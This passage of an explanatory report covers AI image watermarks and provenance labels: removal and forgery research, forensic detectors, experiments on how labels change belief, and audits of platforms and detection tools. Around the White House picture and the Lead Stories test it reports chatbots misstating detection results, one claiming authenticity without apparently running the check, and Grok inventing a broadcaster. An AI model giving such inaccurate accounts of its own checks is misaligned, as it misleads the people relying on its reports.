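where x_ref is the picture that the original editor would have produced, x_edit is the retrained editor's version, and A is a smoothed measure of how many message bits the reader gets right. The target τ was 1 in the main tests, and the two weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the aims. The first term keeps the edit close to what the user asked for, and the second penalises lost bits. With FLUX.1 Kontext, the retraining affects only the last 6 of 28 generation steps, when the layout of the picture is already settled. The results looked almost the same as normal edits, although the retrained editor softened brush strokes and streaks of rain in some general photographs.

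An editor could also achieve high detection by stamping the same mark on every picture, but genuine pictures would then be wrongly flagged. Wu and colleagues checked for this and found that at most 1.1 percent of unmarked pictures came out with a detectable mark. When a picture carried a new random message, 92 to 99 percent of the message's bits came through correctly, while agreement with the message used in training stayed at chance level.

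AI editing need not destroy watermarks, but someone has to choose to preserve them. Wu and colleagues trained the editor for one watermark at a time, whereas a commercial service would have to support the marks of several competitors. It might find it simpler to put its own mark on the output, which would at least show that AI was involved. A forger who runs an open-weight editor at home has no reason to install a version that keeps marks.

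### Deliberate removal

None of the treatments so far was an attack on the watermark. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible, and say they focused on making the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) report a 100 percent success rate in removing SynthID from images while keeping visual quality high, without access to the watermark reader.

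This is compatible with the 99.72 percent in Google's test, which covered everyday changes, not attempts to defeat the mark. It also fits the impossibility theorem and suggests that SynthID can be removed in practice as well as in theory, at least by people with research skills.

Evidence from outside the universities is weaker. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* (2026) describes a software developer's claim that they can both remove and forge the watermark. The developer's main figure was a 91 percent drop in a statistical measure of the signal, not a count of pictures that Google's reader missed. PPC Land notes that nobody had independently replicated the work. Google denies the claim, according to techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*.

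### The traces that removal leaves

Someone who removes a mark still needs the picture to pass as an ordinary one. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers have judged removal attacks too generously by asking only whether the mark is gone and the picture still looks good. They add a third condition, that a forensic detector should be unable to tell that a mark was removed.

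They tested six removal methods. In the basic design, they split a pool of 157,984 pictures in half, left one half clean, and ran the other half through a remover. They then trained a detector to tell the two groups apart. To keep the detector from learning irrelevant differences, they standardised the file formats and applied the same kinds of light edits, such as cropping and recompression, to both groups.

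Each detector trained for a single remover caught at least 99 percent of the processed pictures, with a target of 1 percent false alarms. One detector for all six removers caught 97.62 percent. In a separate test of 750 outputs from five of the methods, only one picture lost its mark while also staying close enough to the original and escaping the detector.

Requiring all three on the same picture was important. Suppose a remover erases the mark from half the pictures but ruins them, and leaves the other half looking fine with the mark intact. Multiplying the two success rates gives 25 percent, although a forger could use none of the pictures.

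An attacker can also adapt to a detector. When Goonatilake and Ateniese altered one remover's outputs to evade a fixed detector, 99.97 percent of them got past it. A newly trained detector then separated those outputs from clean pictures perfectly. This suggests that a defender can keep up by retraining on examples of the latest removal method, but the study did not show that a detector would work against a remover missing from its training data. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, under idealised assumptions, a remover could preserve a picture's content and replace its fine detail so well that the result would be statistically identical to a clean picture.

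For the restaurant bill, the traces matter only if the accounts department runs such a detector. A mark reader would show only that there is no watermark. In the earlier example, only one checker in five looked for a mark, and presumably fewer would run a second, more specialised program that needs regular retraining.

Those who did would face many false alarms. Take the same 1,000,000 receipts as before, with 5,000 AI forgeries. The editor marked 4,500 of these, and 1,350 lost the mark. If deliberate removal caused all of those losses, a detector that catches 99 percent would flag about 1,337 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would also flag about 9,987 other receipts. The share of flagged receipts with a removed mark would be

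1,337 / (1,337 + 9,987) = 0.118

or about 12 percent. Honest receipts that employees had cleaned up with AI could make the share lower still, if the detector mistook the clean-up for removal.

### Marks on pictures that should not have them

Someone may forge a mark to make a genuine picture look AI-made, as a landlord might to discredit a tenant's photograph of a mouldy wall. Gowal and colleagues list forgery, alongside removal, as one of an attacker's two main aims, because a false mark can wrongly attribute an incriminating picture to a company or its users. A detection tool's mistake can have a similar effect without any forgery. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool described five politicians' images as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not.

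Gowal and colleagues describe two ways to counter forged watermarks. The first is to make the watermark's signal vary with the picture's content, as they trained SynthID to do, to reduce the chance that a watermark copied from one image will work on another. The second is to store a fingerprint, a compact numerical summary, of every picture the company generates, and to accept a picture as the company's own only if it has the right watermark and matches a stored fingerprint. That makes forgery harder, but storage costs money and false matches increase as the collection grows, so the company eventually has to delete old fingerprints.

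A company has to be careful about who gets its watermark reader, since attackers can learn from it. A future watermark could include a cryptographic signature that anyone can verify but only the company can create. Gowal and colleagues expect such signatures to require larger messages than today's watermarks hold.

Neither a content-dependent signal nor a fingerprint fully protects the words on a document. SynthID-O's reader found 100 percent of marks after overlays of text and logos, even at the most severe setting. The mark is therefore very robust, but someone could also add a damaging sentence to a harmless marked picture in a paint program, and the watermark would still point to the AI company. A fingerprint that tolerates everyday changes would probably still match too. The hash in signed metadata would reveal the change, but only while the metadata remains attached.

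Signed metadata and a watermark can also contradict each other. For example, an AI tool might generate a picture of a dented car and add a watermark. If the user then crops the picture in an ordinary photo program that signs its files, the program records the crop but not the use of the AI tool. The resulting record can pass every check. An insurer who reads only the metadata sees a properly signed photograph with no mention of AI, even though the watermark shows that AI was involved.

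A joint audit avoids this by reading both marks and comparing them:

| Signed metadata | Watermark | What the checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Records AI use | Found | The marks agree that an AI tool processed the picture |
| Records AI use | Not found | AI was probably used; the tool added no watermark, or the watermark was lost |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Found | The marks conflict: the record may be incomplete, or the watermark forged or a false alarm |
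| Valid, no mention of AI | Not found | No sign of AI, but no proof that the picture is true |
| Missing | Found | An AI tool probably processed the picture, and its history is unknown |
| Missing | Not found | Nothing learned |

The third row is the most valuable because neither mark alone would reveal the conflict. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, 1,000,000 genuine photographs with signed records would produce about 1,000 apparent contradictions. A conflict can also arise without dishonesty, if someone crops an AI picture in a program that fails to record its origin.

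The audit requires access to both the C2PA and SynthID readers. C2PA's standard is open, but PPC Land reports that SynthID has no public decoder and that checks run on Google's servers. The European Union's code of practice gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, which could make joint audits much easier for an insurer or employer.

### How many forgers would bother?

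For watermarks, the tests suggest a better way to think about the 70 percent survival rate. Let p be the share of forgers who remove the mark on purpose, and suppose that they always succeed. The others only crop, compress or otherwise handle the picture normally, and 99.7 percent of their marks survive. Overall survival is then

0.997 × (1 − p)

The original 70 percent corresponds to a p of about 0.3. If the other three steps of the bill example stay the same, marking stops about 15 percent of forgeries when 5 percent of forgers remove the mark, and about 3 percent when 80 percent do.

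Laboratory tests cannot measure p because the researchers choose which pictures to attack. A diner who wants an extra 100 euros may never have heard of watermarks. Someone who sells forged payslips has more at stake and can learn the technique once, then use it for many customers. p could therefore be low among all forgers but high among those who cause the largest losses.

Records of detected fraud would help, but they underrepresent forgers who remove the mark, because those forgers are more likely to escape detection. Even when an employer uncovers a forged bill with no mark, it usually cannot tell whether the forger removed the mark or used a tool that never added one.

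## Experiments on people: what a label changes and what it does not

Suppose a mark survives, a platform displays it as a visible label, and the viewer notices it. To study what happens next, researchers typically show one group a fake with a label and another group the same fake without the label, then compare their answers. Most of these experiments use false pictures or videos of the kind found on social media, so their results apply more to deceiving the public than to the restaurant bill.

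### Belief in a false picture

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, and most participants saw a small warning banner below it. Participants first rated how likely they were to share the post and then, after an unrelated task, rated how much they believed its claim on a five-point scale.

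On average, the labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first of two experiments and by 0.25 in the second. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 would mean that about 60 percent of people who saw no label believed the post more than the typical person who saw one did. If the label had no effect, that figure would be 50 percent.

The effect on belief depended somewhat on the label's wording. In the first experiment, a label saying only that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while one calling it altered, manipulated or fabricated lowered belief by 0.27. In the second, a label saying both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The plain AI label reduced willingness to share by only 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations in the two experiments, and neither drop was statistically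 significant. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people also share things because they are entertaining.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union for yes-or-no judgments of 24 news posts. Some participants saw "AI-Generated" in a corner of the AI images. When a false claim came with an AI image, participants correctly rejected it 84.9 percent of the time if the image had a label and 82.1 percent if it did not. The label therefore prevented about one in six mistakes. However, the instructions told everyone to look for false claims, so even participants who saw no labels were probably more suspicious than people scrolling through a feed.

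Some viewers also miss a label or forget its content. A few of Wittenberg's participants admitted they had not spotted the banner at first. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image. Some of the pictures carried a credit or label. Participants remembered the picture's origin poorly, and many thought even the real photograph was synthetic. The labels did little to correct these mistakes.

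### Knowing that a video is fake

A viewer who accepts that a video is fake should ignore it as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people do. They made a one-minute deepfake in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seems to admit taking a bribe. Before watching, some participants read that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and a short explanation of deepfakes. Afterwards they rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

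The first experiment had 175 American participants. Those who had read the warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in a control group that watched a version with noise over the incriminating words. The second experiment had 275 American participants and added a group that saw the deepfake without a warning. That group's average was 2.14, compared with 0.62 with the warning and −0.29 in the control group. Without the warning, the deepfake raised the average rating 2.43 points above the control group's. The warning removed 1.52 of those points, or about 63 percent.

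A third experiment, with 223 British participants, used a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. The table shows how many participants in the second and third experiments thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor performing the same script, and some of these received the false warning that it was a deepfake.

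| Video | No warning | Warned that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real recording | 83.3% | 78.9% |

Each percentage comes from only 34 to 60 people, but the warning clearly helped against the deepfakes and clearly did not finish the job. Disbelief in the warning explains only part of this. Among warned participants who said that the deepfake was fake, 54, 45 and 50 percent in the three experiments still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. (The 45 percent includes people who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.)

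This finding is less damning than it sounds. Clark and Lewandowsky counted "maybe" as a yes, so some of these people may have only suspected that the video was fake, in which case giving it some weight was reasonable. The experiment was also about a fictional person. Participants knew almost nothing about Carter except what the video showed, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation mentioned such confusion.

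A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), gave participants more of the story. It reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read a 399-word account of a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a witness names a local politician as the driver. The warning described the video as "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false".

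People who read the warning considered the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who read only the account. Setting aside the other factors the researchers varied, the warning explained about 13 percent of the variation in guilt scores in the first experiment and 6 percent in the second. The warning and a voiceover saying that the witness had fraud convictions together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

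Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warning leaves a gap in the story. Viewers know that someone drove the car, and if they have no other suspect, the accusation is still their only answer. If this explanation is right, a label that also described the original picture might work better, but neither experiment tested one.

Fakes can also hurt politicians even when people don't believe them. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. But most of the negative feeling had faded by the end of the week.

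### Pictures without a label

Labels on some pictures can change how people judge the rest. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users six real photographs and six AI images, and asked whether each pictured event had taken place. Two of the three groups saw a label on half of the AI images, "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, either label lowered a picture's perceived authenticity by about 0.09 (0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations). The perceived authenticity of pictures without a label rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations).

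Most of this gain seems to have gone to the right pictures. Real photographs gained 0.024, while unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, which was not statistically significant. If we nevertheless take the 0.011 at face value and a platform labels a share s of its AI fakes, the average change in their perceived authenticity is

−0.09s + 0.011(1 − s)

This is negative whenever s is above about 11 percent, so even patchy labelling would lower average belief in AI fakes. With the larger gain of 0.019, the threshold would be 17 percent. The formula treats the gain as constant however many fakes have labels, but the gain would probably grow as people came to expect labels everywhere. A lower average also does not protect people from a determined deceiver, who will try to avoid having their fakes labelled.

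Other experiments found more worrying effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, in which 11,044 participants judged political news posts, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In Höltervennhoff's study, people who saw labels on AI images were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. AI marks cannot flag those claims, because the photographs are real. Explaining the labelling system to people may not prevent these effects. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research on credibility warnings in which unlabelled items still gained credibility after participants had learned how the labelling worked.

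Labels also have a downside for honest users. Both Höltervennhoff and colleagues and *The Unintended Consequences* found that people were less likely to believe a true claim if its AI image had a label. Many participants seem to have taken "AI-generated" to mean "false". A charity that illustrates an accurate report with an AI picture could therefore lose readers' trust by disclosing this.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured the overall result with a standard index of how well people tell true from false:

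d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who cannot tell true claims from false ones scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse at telling true from false, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

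That result depends on the mix of posts. Half of the AI images in the study accompanied true claims, and the researchers wrote those captions themselves because they could not find enough posts that paired AI images with true claims. Where most realistic AI news pictures illustrate false claims, treating the label as a sign of falsehood would work better than it did in the study.

### Could better labels do more?

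Supporters of labels can reply that small effects add up. The fake video of Haifa got more than 700,000 views. If each view came from a different person and Höltervennhoff's percentages applied, a label would have prevented about 19,600 people from believing it. About 105,700 would still have believed it, but a label imposes little burden and leaves the post available to everyone. Höltervennhoff and colleagues think that a small positive effect might "go a long way" if platforms do not use labels as an excuse to drop other safeguards.

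Better wording could help too, though the evidence is mixed. Wittenberg's strongest labels mentioned possible deception, but in the German study "Misleading" worked no better than "AI-generated". A "Misleading" label is also harder to automate, because an AI editor can add "AI-generated" to every output but cannot predict which outputs will mislead anyone. A platform or fact-checker can judge this better once the picture appears with a claim attached.

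*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) showed 105 participants AI images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. Participants found the detailed labels more transparent but engaged with the images just as much regardless of the level of detail.

Placement looks more promising. The Dais' *Human or AI* tested several designs on Canadians in a mock Facebook feed. Small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, and full-screen labels worked best. But a full-screen warning would be excessive for trivial edits, such as removing a lamp post from a holiday photo, and Wittenberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that labels become less effective as people see more of them. Prominent labels would probably have to be rare, so someone would again have to decide which edits get one.

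### From casual viewers to paid checkers

None of these studies recruited insurance claims handlers. Höltervennhoff and colleagues paid each participant £2.86, and half finished the survey within ten minutes. Participants faced no penalty for being fooled, whereas a claims handler who is fooled loses the employer's money. A handler can also ask for a card statement before deciding.

This should make professionals more likely to act on a mark. But they also see pictures all day, and if six out of seven marked receipts are honest, as in the earlier example, an accounts clerk could easily get used to approving them. We cannot learn which effect would be stronger from an experiment in which people see a few labels once.

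The bill example assumed that a clerk who finds a mark acts on it 90 percent of the time. If clerks instead behaved like the warned viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, roughly half of whom still relied on the video, marking would stop about 6 percent of forgeries instead of 11. The 6 percent figure is probably too low, because an employer could require a card statement for every marked bill, whether or not the clerk believed the bill was false.

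### What a label does for the person shown

Studies of labels on sexualised edits should measure how wrongful people find the edits, rather than whether people believe them. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, described different deepfake videos to a representative sample of American adults and asked how wrongful they considered each one. Labelling a non-pornographic deepfake as fictional made it seem substantially less wrongful. The label did not have this effect for pornographic deepfakes made without consent, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for the people who made them.

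In a follow-up, participants judged making and spreading deepfake pornography to be as harmful as spreading real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Real images do not deceive anyone about what happened, so participants evidently did not think the harm of deepfakes came mainly from deception. Mahr, a technology researcher, argues similarly that sexualised deepfakes are "not simply deceptive media" but a means of exercising power over the people in them.

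If anything, the public may overestimate how well labels work on other deepfakes. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, people who had read the warning still rated Carter's suitability for public office 1.32 points lower on the same seven-point scale than the control group did.

Most Americans want both labels and removal. In Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds*, 84 percent agreed that AI content on social media should have clear labels and watermarks, and 81 percent that platforms should have to remove unauthorised deepfakes.

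These are all the opinions of onlookers. Victims of sexual deepfakes have described leaving their jobs and making lasting changes to their behaviour and relationships, but we cannot tell from these accounts how much a label would have spared them. Researchers cannot ethically test this by publishing such pictures with and without labels, but they could ask victims whether the people around them knew the picture was fake, and whether that made any difference.

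## Audits of services in use: whether marks are added, kept and read correctly

In the experiments on viewers, researchers added the labels themselves. In ordinary use, people learn something from a mark only if the generator adds it, the platforms that handle the picture keep or display it, and a mark reader reports it correctly. Journalists and academics have audited each of these steps, mostly with the kind of pictures and videos people post on social media.

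### Which generators add marks

In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2026) surveyed 50 widely used AI image generators and found that 19 (38 percent) had adequate watermarking and 9 (18 percent) had adequate deepfake labelling. They counted machine-readable metadata as watermarking, as well as signals in the pixels. Labels had to appear in the picture itself, since a notice on the generator's website does not stay with the picture when it is shared. The labelling figure is less certain than the watermarking figure, because the preprint, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), gave the same 38 percent for watermarking but only 8 percent for labelling.

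The researchers did this survey before European law required such marks, and companies had mixed incentives to add them. Customers often want pictures with no sign of AI in them, but a company that trains its own models has a reason to mark its output, because models tend to get worse when trained on AI-generated pictures.

The survey also counts every generator once, however many people use it. The share of pictures that are marked is probably much higher than the share of generators that mark them, because some of the biggest companies now add marks. Google said in May 2025 that SynthID had marked more than 10 billion items, and a year later that the total was over 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land. In October 2026 Google put the total at more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). These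 totals do not show what share of AI pictures are marked, because nobody knows how many are unmarked.

OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark in May 2026, filling the most obvious gap. It was the first major rival of Google to put the watermark in its own output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. Other partners include the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Apple will join soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

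Many pictures still have no SynthID watermark, including those that OpenAI's tools made before the company began adding it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), an association of public broadcasters, compared the companies' watermark readers and found that Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also has its own invisible watermarks. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave marks out altogether.

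A company may also mark some of its output and not the rest. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in 2025, the version for software developers added neither the visible logo nor Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Meta helps steer C2PA, but files from its AI website did not seem to contain Content Credentials when Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested the site in March 2026. The Oversight Board (2026) also expressed concern about reports that Meta applies the C2PA standard inconsistently to content from its own AI tools.

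The forged-bill example assumed that 90 percent of forged bills get a mark. That seems reasonable for a diner who uses ChatGPT or Google's Gemini because it is on their phone. If the diner instead picked one of the 50 surveyed generators at random, and it could edit the bill, the figure would be 38 percent and marking would stop about 5 forgeries in 100 instead of 11. A forger looking for a tool without marks would have had 31 of the 50 to choose from.

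### What social platforms keep and show

When somebody posts a marked file, the platform can read the mark and show viewers a label. It can also leave the mark in place so that anyone who saves the file can check it later. In October 2025, reporters from The Washington Post tested both. They made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see. Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for AI images, but TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. The reporters tested only one video, which is not enough to estimate a success rate.

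Indicator ran a larger test that month, publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

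Incompatible formats caused many of these failures. The three companies all recorded AI use with the same vocabulary, but they stored the records in different places, and each platform checked only some of those places. The table is based on an analysis by IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body for photo metadata.

| Maker of the AI tool | How the file recorded AI use | Instagram | LinkedIn | Pinterest |
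|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA record, simpler form | Missed | Recognised | Recognised |
| Google | C2PA record, more complex form | Missed | Recognised | Missed |
| Meta | Ordinary photo metadata | Recognised in some images | Missed | Recognised |

This probably explains the tie at 67 percent. If Indicator used similar numbers of items from each company, a platform that recognised two companies' records perfectly and ignored the third's would label two-thirds of the items. Fixing a good part of the problem is therefore easier than making a watermark that nobody can remove. IPTC recommends that generators record AI use in both formats, and platforms could also look for both.

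In a later audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted marked output from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61 percent of the uploads, a somewhat better result than in Indicator's audit, but commonly removed the marks afterwards. The two audits used different mixes of tools and platforms, so comparing them does not show how much the platforms improved between March and September.

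The same researchers also used search terms related to AI and to risks such as election interference to collect 10,722 posts by other people. Experts examined 500 of them. Only 33 percent of the deepfakes they identified had a platform label, and the median deepfake had 160,000 views. The researchers counted any lifelike and misleading fake as a deepfake, even if it might have been made in Photoshop, so some of these posts never had an AI mark to read.

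The two percentages allow a crude estimate of how many did. Suppose that the platforms labelled 61 percent of the deepfakes that arrived with a mark and none of the others. The share that arrived with one would then be

0.33 / 0.61 = 0.54

or about 54 percent. The real share could be higher, because the 61 percent comes from fresh files, while people often post copies of copies whose marks are harder to read. It could also be lower if the platforms recognised some unmarked deepfakes by other means. But if the estimate is roughly right, even perfect mark readers on every platform would have left nearly half of these deepfakes without a label.

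*Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a stricter rule that Meta announced for Instagram and Facebook on 2 December 2026. Users must label realistic AI content, and if Meta detects AI content without a label, it will show the post to fewer people. The user can restore the post's reach by adding the label or asking for a review. This gives honest users a reason to disclose, but Meta still has to detect what other users leave unlabeled, and Instagram did worst in Indicator's March test.

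Meta's rule exempts pictures with only minimal edits. This is reasonable for removing a lamp post, but the exemption would also cover changing one digit on a document if Meta judges edits by how much of the picture changed. The European Commission's guidelines on deepfakes instead exempt routine corrections, such as cropping and colour adjustment, but cover edits that change what the picture means.

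A diner can email a forged bill to the accounts department without passing it through a social platform. The platform tests are still relevant to any employer whose expense software shrinks or converts uploaded photographs, as social platforms do, because that software could delete the signed metadata before a clerk could read it.

### What mark readers get wrong

Until recently, most people could check for a SynthID watermark only by asking a chatbot. On 6 October 2026 Google opened a detection website to anyone who signs in. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) describes the site's two possible results. "Watermark detected" means that the file was probably made or edited with an AI model that uses SynthID. "Watermark not detected" means that the detector found no confident signal, which Google warns does not rule out AI. The site covers Google,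 OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Its terms forbid bulk checking by software, so an insurer could not use it to check all its claims, although Google has previewed a separate service for businesses.

Google says people make about 1 million SynthID checks a day across its products. Its totals for May and October imply that the number of marked items grew by roughly 570 million a day between those months. Marking therefore far outpaces checking, with about one check for every 570 new marked items. Most AI pictures deceive nobody and need no check, which makes this gap less alarming.

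Google also concedes that in very rare cases the site detects a watermark in content that never had one. It gives no error rate there. Even at a rate of 0.01 percent, 1 million checks a day would produce close to 100 false alarms a day if most of the files had no watermark.

The best-known error involved the White House. In January 2026 its X account posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during an arrest. Less than an hour before, the homeland security secretary had posted a photograph of the same scene in which she looked composed. For The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), reporters asked Gemini whether the picture contained SynthID, and got three different answers:

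- Google's AI had probably made or altered the White House picture, and the secretary's version appeared to be the original.
- The White House picture was an authentic photograph. This answer did not mention SynthID at all.
- SynthID showed that the picture was not made with Google's AI, though another company's AI might have been involved.

The second answer was the chatbot's failure, since it apparently never ran the check. As for the first and third, either the reader first detected a watermark that wasn't there, or it later missed a real one, or the chatbot misreported one of the results. Outsiders could not tell which, because only Google had a reader, and Google said it could not reproduce the first answer. The White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored, so even if the third answer was correct, it did not show that the picture was authentic.

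In *Warning*, a July 2026 article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk traced another error to Gemini, the chatbot that passed on the detection tool's results. Schenk opened four chats and uploaded a real photo or video and an AI-made one to each, varying which came first. In every chat, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file when Schenk asked about the second. The watermarks were intact, and Gemini's correct first answer in each chat suggests that the detection tool worked too. An accounts clerk who checked a pile of receipts in one chat would have got the first receipt's verdict for all of them.

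Google fixed this by 16 July. The same fault cannot easily explain the White House case, where Gemini's first answer gave different verdicts on files the reporters had uploaded together.

In other cases the watermark itself seems to have failed. The EBU photographed a screen showing an AI image from Google, and Google's reader did not find the watermark in the photograph. The EBU does not say how often this happens. Rephotographing deserves a proper test, because it is not among the six groups of changes in Google's published study and is well suited to forging a bill. Employees normally submit photographs of receipts, so a diner could print the altered bill, crumple it and photograph it on a table. That would also remove the signed metadata and make the bill look more convincing.

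A Reuters analysis in July 2026, which the EBU describes, found that Meta's watermark reader missed some of the company's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the watermark.

It is less clear what went wrong when Google's tool described five politicians' images as "made or edited" with AI. Full Fact published its findings on 21 October 2026, two weeks after Google opened the tool's website to everyone, and Google updated the detector in response. If the politicians were right that nobody had used AI, the detector raised false alarms. But a person can use AI without knowing it, for example through a phone's retouching feature. In that case the detector was right and the problem was the wording, because "made or edited" covers both an invented event and a brightened face. The watermark does not distinguish the two, as Google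 acknowledged in Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*.

Chatbots can misread even a visible label. The Decoder describes a test in which the disinformation monitor NewsGuard gave chatbots Sora videos that still had their logo. Grok failed to recognise 30 percent of them as AI-made and ChatGPT 7.5 percent, while Gemini recognised them all. Grok attributed one fake report about fighter jets to "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist.

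A checker also has to choose the right detector. Meta's and ByteDance's detectors recognise only their own companies' marks, so someone who doesn't know a picture's source may have to upload it to several websites. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. A clerk can run one check on a suspicious bill in about a minute, but running four or five on every bill would take longer than many employers would accept for a 142-euro claim.

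### Marks found after a picture has spread

Watermarks have still exposed some widely shared fakes. In early 2026, fabricated photographs showed the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and Mamdani's mother, the film-maker Mira Nair. The news agency AFP reported in *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds', study says* (The Star) that researchers, including its own fact-checkers, had found SynthID watermarks in the images. This was strong evidence that visual inspection could not have provided, but it came only after the pictures had received millions of views on X.

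In July, a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed also spread widely before the fact-checking site Snopes found the watermark, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Two months later, a SynthID check linked a fake photograph of the British home secretary in a keffiyeh to OpenAI's tools, as Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) describes. That check would have found nothing before OpenAI adopted the watermark in May.

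The people who made these fakes evidently used a mainstream tool and did not remove its watermark. This is some evidence that casual forgers often don't try to remove watermarks, although this list would not include anyone who succeeded.

A late discovery is still useful for a news picture, because a fact-checker can inform everyone who sees the picture afterwards and platforms can use the finding to label further copies. It does not help people who have already seen the picture and don't return to it. In Höltervennhoff's experiment, labels prevented about one in six mistaken beliefs. If the label appears only after 80 percent of the views, and works equally well on the rest, it prevents about one in 30. Platforms could avoid much of this loss by reading marks when people upload pictures, so the 61 percent labelling rate matters more than whether a public reader exists.

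A payment is different because one decision settles it. If the accounts department checks the bill before paying, the mark can save the whole 100 euros. If it checks a month later, the mark can only help it recover the money. An employer can usually do so, since it knows who submitted the bill and will probably pay that person again. A shop that refunds a stranger because of a picture of a broken vase may not be able to.

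Repeated fraud gives the checker more chances. Suppose that a diner alters ten bills in the same way, so that either all ten arrive with a readable mark or none do. With the original numbers, the marks arrive in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent of cases, and each marked bill then has a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 percent chance of exposing the fraud. The chance that the employer catches the diner at least once is

0.63 × (1 − 0.82¹⁰) = 0.54

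or 54 percent, compared with 11 percent for a single bill. An employer that keeps the original files can also go back and check the earlier bills after it finds the first forgery.

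## Document fraud in practice: whether employers, insurers and banks look for marks

In the forged-bill example, we assumed that one checker in five looks for a mark. That was a guess, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. Most of the evidence is what checkers, and the companies that sell them software, say about their own methods. Several expense-software companies search image files for metadata that AI tools leave behind, so they would probably notice a Content Credentials record if it was still attached. Insurers and banks describe their metadata checks more vaguely. None of them seems to have said publicly that it reads SynthID watermarks.

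### Expense claims

Many large employers use expense software to check receipts first, and staff review only the ones it flags. A software supplier that starts checking for provenance marks therefore does so for all its customers at once.

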